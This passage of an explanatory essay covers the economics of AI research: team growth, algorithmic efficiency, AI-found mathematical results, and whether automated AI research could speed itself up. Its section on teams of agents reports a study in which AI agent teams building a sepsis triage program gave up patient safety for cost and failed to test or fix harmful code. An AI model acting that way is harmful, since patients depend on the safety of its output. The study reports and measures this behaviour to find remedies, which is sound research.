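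### Larger teams

The evidence on team size is much better. The mean number of authors per paper at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024 (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026, *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*). That is about 3 percent growth a year, twice the rate for science and engineering as a whole between 1955 and 2000.

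AI research teams have kept growing in recent years. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Academic teams grew from about 4 authors in 2021 to about 5 in 2025, and industry teams were larger.

However, AI teams are not unusually large by the standards of other sciences. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) found an average of 3.5 authors per article in computer science, compared with 5.7 in medicine and 5.3 in biology, in a dataset of 17 million articles published since 2000. Author lists grew in many fields at once, so at least some of the growth in AI teams probably has causes unrelated to AI.

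One such cause could be "gift" authorship, in which people who contributed little appear as authors. Cunningham and colleagues suspect it because researchers' output fell when each paper's credit was divided equally among its authors. Larger teams may also have spent more time on coordination, which would also lower output counted this way.

In AI, output per author has hardly changed. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) splits the growth in AI preprints from the early 2010s to 2023–25 into growth in the number of authors and growth in papers per author. When credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors, the growth in authors accounts for 102.7 percent of the total, so output per author fell slightly. Authors must therefore have joined more papers each, nearly enough to offset the growth in team size. Inventors, by contrast, produced fewer patents per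 person as teams grew.

Steady output per author means that an AI paper takes about as many person-years as before, if authors still spend the same share of their time on research. But if most of the additional papers add little, each real advance now takes more work.

The largest projects have grown far more than the average team. The AlexNet paper had 3 authors, the transformer paper had 8, and the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, had 31. Google's first report on its Gemini models, from 2023, lists more than 1,000 people. These lists are better evidence of rising effort than of narrowing expertise. Gemini was a large engineering project that used the idea described in the transformer paper. A report on a commercial model credits people who managed data centres, collected data and tested the product, much as a particle physics paper credits the people who built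 the detector.

Employers also influence who works with whom. Maganur and Kejriwal found that academics and company researchers write papers together much less often than they would if authors paired up at random. Companies have computing power that universities can't afford, and reasons to keep their methods secret. Some of the knowledge a team lacks may therefore be held by people who are not allowed to join it.

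### Longer reference lists

The length of a paper's reference list is a rough measure of how much earlier work the researchers used. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the average NeurIPS paper cited about 11 works in 1987 and about 61 in 2022. If authors must understand what they cite, a newcomer to the field now has several times as much to read as in 1987.

The growth in reference lists probably overstates how much more newcomers have to learn. NeurIPS grew from fewer than 100 papers a year to about 4,500, so authors have far more recent work to acknowledge, whether or not they needed it. Many references are also to software and datasets, which researchers can use without knowing how they were made. Reference lists grew across the sciences too, and in Cunningham and colleagues' data the average for computer science is 28, compared with 39 for medicine and 52 for biology. At NeurIPS the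 number fell by about a tenth between 2022 and 2024, to about 55, for unknown reasons, and newcomers can hardly have had a tenth less to learn.

Papers have also become harder to read by the usual formulas, which penalise long words and long sentences. Acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose from 0.33 to 3.21 per 100 words. These changes make the literature harder for outsiders, but most of the acronyms are not lasting knowledge, and few newcomers will need to learn them. About 89 percent of the acronyms in NeurIPS papers appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79 percent in science generally.

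### What each gain in efficiency costs

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in AI methods that give the same performance with less computing. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for the past decade, and a newer estimate for modern models is about sixfold a year. Most of this progress came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

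Research productivity is this rate of progress divided by research effort, as in the studies of chips and crops. If effort quadruples in a year and the rate of progress stays the same, research productivity falls by three quarters.

No single figure captures research effort in AI, because researchers need both time and computing power for experiments. Three proxies give a range:

- The number of AI preprints in Maganur and Kejriwal's data rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025, or by about 1.4 times a year. Since output per author was flat, the number of authors probably grew about as fast.
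- Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues.
- The amount of computing in the largest training runs has grown about 4 times a year. It has grown faster than spending because chips have also become cheaper to use.

If the pace of progress were constant, research productivity would fall by about 27 percent a year by the first measure, 60 percent by the second and 75 percent by the third. Even by the first measure, which counts only authors, it would halve about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for computer chips halved about every ten years.

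The comparison makes AI research look exhausted, but AI methods have also improved much faster than chips. The exponent h in Bloom and colleagues' equation accounts for this difference. When progress is steady, h equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. With continuous compounding, a 2.5-fold yearly increase in effort is a rate of 0.92 and a threefold yearly improvement in methods is a rate of 1.10, so h is about 0.8.

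The next table gives h for each combination. Its last row comes from a small experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026).

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effort measured by authors (1.4× a year) | By spending on computing (2.5×) | By largest training runs (4×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×, decade-long estimate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6×, newer estimate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
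| 1.9×, small-scale experiment | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Most of these values lie between those for chips (0.2) and the American economy (3.4). By the standard of constant percentage growth, ideas in AI have become harder to find in all nine cases. But in the six cases where h is below 1, each unit of effort still adds more efficiency in absolute terms than it used to. The field has kept up its pace because investors multiplied its budget every year, as chipmakers did over a much longer period.

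None of the three proxies measures research effort exactly. Most preprint authors don't work on the most advanced models, so counting them may be a poor way to measure research at the leading companies. Spending on computing includes the machines that serve customers, and the largest training runs mostly produce models rather than test ideas. If companies devoted a falling share of their computing to experiments, research effort grew more slowly than the figures in the second and third columns.

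The estimates of algorithmic progress are no more certain. Patel and Han trained small language models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

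Whether the larger factor reflects ideas depends partly on what counts as an idea. Newer datasets are better because researchers discovered ways to filter them, for example by training a program to predict which texts will help a model. They are also much larger because people copied more of the internet, which is closer to adding raw material.

Patel and Han's models were tiny compared with commercial ones, which could explain why their total is lower than the other estimates. Data quality may matter less for large models. Patel and Han also argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show.

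### Ideas that work only at scale

Some improvements do little for small models and a great deal for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large.

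If a company invents such a method and then buys more computers, the method's measured value rises although the method has not changed. Suppose a company's 2026 model used 3 units of computing, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10 units to match it. The measured gain is about 3.3-fold. Suppose also that the company used only 1 unit in 2025, and that with 1 unit the 2026 methods match what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5. At that fixed scale the gain is only 2.5-fold, and growth in computing power produced the rest.

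Davidson guesses that the bias is small because companies measure progress every few months, between models of fairly similar size. The bias would be larger in the decade-long estimates, which cover a period when the largest training runs grew about a millionfold. Correcting for it would lower the measured rate of progress and raise h. Davidson divides the same two growth rates the other way round to judge whether progress could speed up by itself if AI systems did the research.

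Part of the apparent fall in research productivity may come from duplicated work rather than from harder problems. Rival companies probably make many of the same discoveries in secret, so the industry as a whole gets fewer new ideas for its money than it would if everyone published.

### Faster progress since 2024

AI models have recently been improving faster on measures of what they can do. The evaluator METR introduced one such measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% success rate on. If it succeeds at half of the tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour, however long the model takes.

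The time horizon of the best models used to double about every 210 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

So the rate of progress has risen, at least on tasks of this kind, but research productivity may have fallen. A fall in the doubling time from 185 to 110 days makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year for two years, it rose more than sixfold, and research productivity fell by nearly three quarters. If effort grew only as fast as the number of authors, research productivity fell by about a tenth.

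Even that comparison overstates the contribution of ideas, because a longer time horizon can come from a larger training run that uses the old method as well as from a better method.

Progress in pretraining loss has sped up even more. Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage alone (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score 0.

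OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically assigned the correct next piece of text a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

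Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished OpenAI code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This could mean that researchers suddenly found many better ideas, but the slow period may be stranger than the fast one. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, as much as the first line falls in more than three and a half years. Later models therefore seem to have improved little on GPT-4 in this respect until 2026.

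gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a model, code-named Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had unused computing power with which to train still larger models. On this reading, the steep line shows stored-up ideas and new inputs arriving together, and the pace should slow once the company has caught up. The argument relies partly on outside guesses about OpenAI's training schedule, but it fits the flat stretch after GPT-4 well.

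Loss also misses much of the progress in between. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. Broader measures don't show the break of 2026 either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability stayed on trend while loss did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning, which loss doesn't measure.

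### More effort or easier problems?

Reinforcement learning may have made progress easier for a time. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

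The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it a year later. If so, a new method made easy improvements possible, as new treatments may have done in cancer research before the mid-1980s.

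METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems that help with the research, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this well, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

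The two explanations have opposite implications for research productivity. If AI systems did most of the additional work, research effort rose, and we would expect faster progress even if ideas were becoming harder to find. If effort rose little, the problems must have become easier. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks both happened, and notes that the less one attributes the speed-up to AI assistance, the more one has to attribute it to easier progress. Easier progress is the more likely explanation for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because AI agents were still poor at research then. Both explanations are plausible for Anthropic's speed-up in 2025.

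### From paper to product

AI products can reach users much faster than drugs, because companies can release software without years of trials. The table shows how long some well-known methods took to go from the first paper to an early product with many users.

| Method | Paper | Product | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory, a network for sequences such as speech | 1997 | Google voice search, 2015 | 18 |
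| Translation with a single neural network | 2014 | Google Translate, 2016 | 2 |
| Diffusion, which makes images by removing noise | 2015 | DALL·E 2, 2022 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| BERT, a language model for understanding text | 2018 | Google Search, 2019 | 1 |
| Chain of thought, or step-by-step written reasoning | 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2 |

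The lags seem to shrink, but this list, like Enos's list of inventions, can include recent methods only if they succeeded quickly. The examples are also famous successes rather than a random sample.

The starting dates are debatable too. BERT took one year to reach Google Search, or two years counting from the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture BERT uses. Researchers had proposed mixtures of experts by 1991, long before the design became common in large language models.

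AI methods often have to wait for enough computing power or data, rather than for testing or approval. Long short-term memory needed faster chips and large collections of recorded speech before it could beat older systems. Methods that help only large models will look disappointing until someone can afford to train one. If gw is right about Spud, some of OpenAI's improvements waited up to two years for a training run that could use them. Spending more on computers would have shortened these waits, but adding researchers would not have helped much.

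### Like physics in the 1920s?

Quantum mechanics made much of classical physics unnecessary for newcomers, and for a while physicists did their great work at younger ages. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, may have had a similar effect on AI research. Before 2012, a specialist in computer vision or translation had to learn techniques that experts had designed by hand over decades. Neural networks replaced most of those techniques, and the same few ideas now work for images, speech and text. In Jones's terms, the required depth of knowledge fell, and a student who knew linear algebra, calculus and programming could reach the frontier quickly. The careers of Gomez and Radford fit this account.

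The growth of AI research fits the burden-of-knowledge explanation less clearly. Many people entered the field within a few years, which suggests that the preparation was manageable. But Li, Niu and colleagues found that most authors who were new to posting computer science preprints had already published elsewhere. These authors brought years of training with them, and some may only have changed where they published.

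AI research differs from physics most in its reliance on teams. Heisenberg needed little more than paper to develop matrix mechanics, but to show that a new idea works, AI researchers often need a training run that costs millions of dollars and takes many people to organise. Each advance in a field can therefore take more effort even when newcomers have little to learn. That combination fits fishing out, or the growing cost of equipment, better than a growing burden of knowledge.

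The resemblance may also be temporary. Physicists' ages began to rise again once quantum mechanics was established, and deep learning now has a large literature and specialists in data, chips, training methods and safety. Records of AI researchers from before and after 2012, like those Jones and Weinberg used for physicists, would show whether the revolution shortened researchers' training and whether that training has begun to lengthen again.

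## Can AI systems that do research lift the burden of knowledge?

The burden of knowledge exists because people can't inherit what their teachers know. But once a company has trained an AI model, it can run thousands of copies, and each copy starts with everything the model has learned. AI systems that do research could therefore avoid much of the slowdown that Jones describes, though they would still face the obstacles unrelated to learning.

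### What AI changes in Jones's model

In Jones's model, every innovator pays for an education, whereas an AI company pays to train a model once and can then run many copies of it. If training cost $1 billion, each copy's share would be $100,000 with 10,000 copies working as researchers, or $1,000 with a million. Companies still have to train new models as the frontier moves, but the cost of learning no longer rises with the number of researchers. Each copy can also start work without years of study.

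A model can also learn from the literature of every field, while people have to specialize. Greater breadth would give a one-time boost to researchers' inventiveness. It would also remove a lasting drag on growth by keeping their expertise from narrowing as knowledge deepens.

How much this helps depends on what was slowing progress. In the earlier example, two imaginary economies both grow by 0.53 percent a year, but one is slowed by fishing out and the other by a fast-growing burden of knowledge. If researchers' breadth stopped shrinking, growth in the economy with the fast-growing burden would triple to 1.6 percent. In the economy with fishing out, growth would stay at 0.53 percent after the one-time gain.

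AI could still help offset fishing out by adding researchers, even though the remaining discoveries would be as hard to make as before. In Jones's formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of its number of innovators. If that number grew by 5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, both economies would grow five times as fast.

However, copies of one model may duplicate each other's work. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues, who tested leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics. The correlation between any two models' errors was above 0.8. If even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, a thousand copies of one model are unlikely to think as independently as a thousand people.

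AI also can't replace physical experiments by reading about them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), two researchers at Purdue University gave groups of AI agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop) a topic and access to the literature but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. In a sixth area, they could only propose laboratory experiments for someone else to carry out.

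Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. Even if AI removed all the work before a drug's first human trial, about eight years of trials and review would remain. AI could shorten the decades of research on a drug's target, but only the part spent on thinking rather than experiments.

### The unit distance problem

Mathematics is a good place to look for the benefits of AI, because newcomers must learn a great deal of old knowledge and rarely need a laboratory. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems. Three of these results each suggest a different reason for AI's success.

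In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero, however large n becomes. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians verify and simplify the proof. Their version gives an explicit ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

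Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The OpenAI model replaced them with numbers from more complicated systems called number fields. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for the field containing the Gaussian integers. The model used a sequence of fields whose degree grows without limit. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them in coding theory and other areas, but letting the degree grow was new for this problem.

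Thomas Bloom, one of the nine (not the economist who measured research productivity), says that to find the proof, a human would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant part of number theory. He attributes the AI's success to its patience and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

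Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, judges a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that an expert would need fairly few for this proof, beginning with "look for a counterexample". Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would probably require many more, because it involved several surprising ideas.

This is the kind of success we would expect if narrow expertise holds people back, since few people know both discrete geometry and advanced number theory. But breadth was only one advantage. Most people who worked on the problem thought the conjecture was true, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample, however broad their knowledge.

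A later experiment also suggests that breadth and persistence were enough. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system had reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. But the people who ran it already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have affected how they set up the problem.

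### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby points always go to different places. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

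On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this in minutes, but finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that making the determinant constant means satisfying well over a thousand equations, while three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients. He therefore thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have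 found the example.

To explain why it works, Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. But if the starting polynomials change only slightly, so do their roots, and it remains clear which root belongs to which polynomial. The multiplication therefore keeps nearby pairs apart while sending some distant pairs to the same cubic. Tao then restricts it to a suitable three-dimensional space.

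Breadth of knowledge may have mattered little here. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), a mathematician who has worked on the conjecture since 1985 reconstructs essentially the same map with elementary algebra, making the simplest choice at each step. One such choice was to include a coordinate that factors, like 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is x times another polynomial, and this guarantees that the map has no polynomial inverse.

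The reconstruction was much easier than the discovery, because Alpöge's map gave van den Essen the idea of a coordinate that factors. Still, the reconstruction shows that experts already had the necessary techniques and were missing one unexpected construction. We don't know whether the AI found it through an insight or by trying a great many possibilities.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, even though real fluids can't. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

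The strategy came partly from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, it relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one whose speed becomes infinite. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the new step was to make it smooth. (Credit is also disputed: the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster suggests that OpenAI may have benefited from unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.)

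The amount of effort clearly helped. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This comparison is rough, since an agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but it shows how AI can shorten the calendar time of an advance without making the advance easy. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and an OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

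People also directed the effort. OpenAI first had about 100 agents work for 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. When those agents succeeded, staff gave the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and reassigned agents from other problems to join them. Staff also told groups of agents to try different approaches, passed useful findings between them and switched to a better version of the model during the run.

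Only one of the three results, the unit distance proof, gives clear evidence that breadth mattered. All three are successes, and OpenAI had set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem before concentrating on the one included here. All three also show that something exists, such as a counterexample or a flow that breaks down. Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance conjecture was false, because he found it easier to imagine a computer finding a counterexample by luck than producing the major new idea that a proof seemed to require.

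Gowers did not expect this to remain a comfort for long. He bet that AI would soon solve problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI said by late September that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 other open problems.

### People still have to learn

People who want to check or understand an AI's results still have to reach the frontier themselves. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read". Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that it would take them months to review what their agents wrote in weeks. They had checked only part of it, and found no major scientific error in that part. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its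 output.

Proof-checking software can do much of this work in mathematics, though someone still has to confirm that the software checked the statement they meant. The software can't supply an explanation. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". A geometric explanation appeared four days after the counterexample, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026).

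AI might also make learning easier. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learned to program with or without a language model. The two groups learned equally well on average. Those who had the model write solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. AI could therefore lighten the burden for some students and leave others less able to do research on their own.

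### Smaller teams?

If AI supplies expertise that people used to get from collaborators, research teams should shrink. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in 144,930 papers from the publisher PLoS and the Nature journals. It estimates how much of each paper's text AI had substantially modified, on a scale from 0 to 1. For PLoS papers published after ChatGPT's release, a rise from 0 to 1 was associated with a 21.3 percent smaller team, after allowing for the authors' past work, the journal and other differences.

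That figure compares a paper with no AI-modified text to one that AI had modified throughout, and few papers score near the top of the scale. For PLoS, a score of 0.092 was enough to count as high. At the estimated rate, a 0.1 rise in the score goes with a team about 2.4 percent smaller. When Zhang and colleagues matched similar PLoS papers, those with high scores had 5.81 authors on average and the others had 6.07. The matched difference for the Nature journals could easily be due to chance.

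The study also can't show that AI made teams smaller. Small teams may need more help with writing, and the score may reflect authors' English or professional editing rather than AI. On the other hand, the study left out single-author papers, so it would miss cases where someone used AI instead of finding a partner.

Even a real effect would be weak evidence about the burden of knowledge, because polishing a manuscript doesn't require a second field of expertise. Of the other studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, one finds a rebound in single-authored papers in several disciplines, but another finds that AI-related resources are moving toward larger teams.

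### Fewer topics?

AI may help individual scientists while narrowing what they study as a group. Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million natural science papers, as reported by Castellacci and colleagues. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Work that used AI also moved toward areas with plenty of data.

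The productivity figures probably overstate the benefit of AI, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first. The loss of variety is small, but it could matter if the neglected topics still hold easy discoveries. A field could then seem to have few easy discoveries left because researchers keep returning to the same popular topics.

AI agents could also have the opposite effect. An agent can spend days on an approach that would be too risky for someone who needs publications to get a job, and Bloom credits the unit distance proof partly to such persistence. Hao and colleagues studied human scientists who used AI, so their results may be a poor guide to what autonomous agents will study.

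### Teams of agents

Jones's model assumes that forming a team takes no time or resources. Teams of AI agents come closer to meeting this assumption than human teams do, because their members share the same knowledge and a program can assemble them in seconds. But the agents can still work together badly.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of nine agents, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, so even if everyone else was discharged at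 $500, the average would be at least $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams gave up more safety. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. But the gap was not always wider for more capable models. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

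Diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, seems to have been the main reason for the gap in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but for much less of the gap in the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification.

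Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on software and consulting tasks rather than research. Diffusion of responsibility should matter less in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a faulty result no matter which agent made the mistake. It could matter more in fields that have no automatic way to check the whole result.

### Can automated research speed itself up?

AI research is a special case because AI systems that do it can improve themselves. If better methods halve the computing an automated researcher needs, a company can run twice as many on the same machines, and these can then find further improvements. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the number of automated researchers grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

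The condition is that each doubling of cumulative research (all the research done so far) yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the first doubling takes a year.

If each doubling of research yields 1.5 doublings of efficiency, the first doubling makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the company can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the first, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.8 of a year, or about 8.5 months. If each doubling of research yields only half a doubling of efficiency, the company can run 1.4 times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling takes 17 months.

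| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | First doubling of research, months | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the top row, the times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about three and a half years. No real system can grow like that for long. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually slows well before such a point, following an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when this would happen in AI research. In the bottom row, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

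The growth rates in the previous section roughly indicate which row is realistic. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. This ratio equals 1 ÷ h, so progress speeds up when it is above 1. If efficiency triples every year and effort grows as fast as spending on computing, the ratio is about 1.2, just above that threshold.

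The nine combinations of estimates in that section give results from about 0.5 to 5.3, six of them above 1. That is mildly encouraging for people who expect self-acceleration, but the highest values come from counting only authors as research effort and ignoring the growth in computing. Some of the measured efficiency gains also came from larger training runs, as Davidson points out, and would not continue on a fixed stock of computers. But the true value could be higher than the computing-based results if companies have devoted a falling share of their machines to research.

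### Computing as a bottleneck

Sceptics object that AI researchers would have to test their ideas by training models, and a company can't copy a data centre as easily as a program. Suppose that researchers and experiments contribute equally, so that doubling only the number of researchers multiplies the amount of research by √2, or about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then adds only half a doubling to the pace of research. The threshold rises from 1 to 2, and only one or two of the nine estimates exceed 2. If experiments were the only constraint, extra researchers would add nothing.

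Optimists reply that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, a company can run twice as many such experiments on the same machines. The number of researchers and the number of experiments then double together, and the threshold returns to 1. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models.

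The disagreement is largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. Efficiency gains will produce many more experiments if small models reveal which ideas will work in large ones. They won't if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, which supports the sceptics. But the many small improvements that make up most algorithmic progress may be easier to test on small models. Past growth can't easily settle the question, because AI companies expanded their staff and their computing power at the same time.

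In practice the stock of computers isn't fixed either. According to Genewein and colleagues, rising investment and cheaper chips have increased the available computing power almost fourfold a year. Progress could therefore remain fast even if AI research never becomes self-accelerating, as long as investment continues. But Genewein and colleagues also warn that more efficient software may not bring proportionally greater abilities. If each further step in ability takes several times as much effective computing as the last, even exponential growth in efficiency would produce only steady gains in ability.
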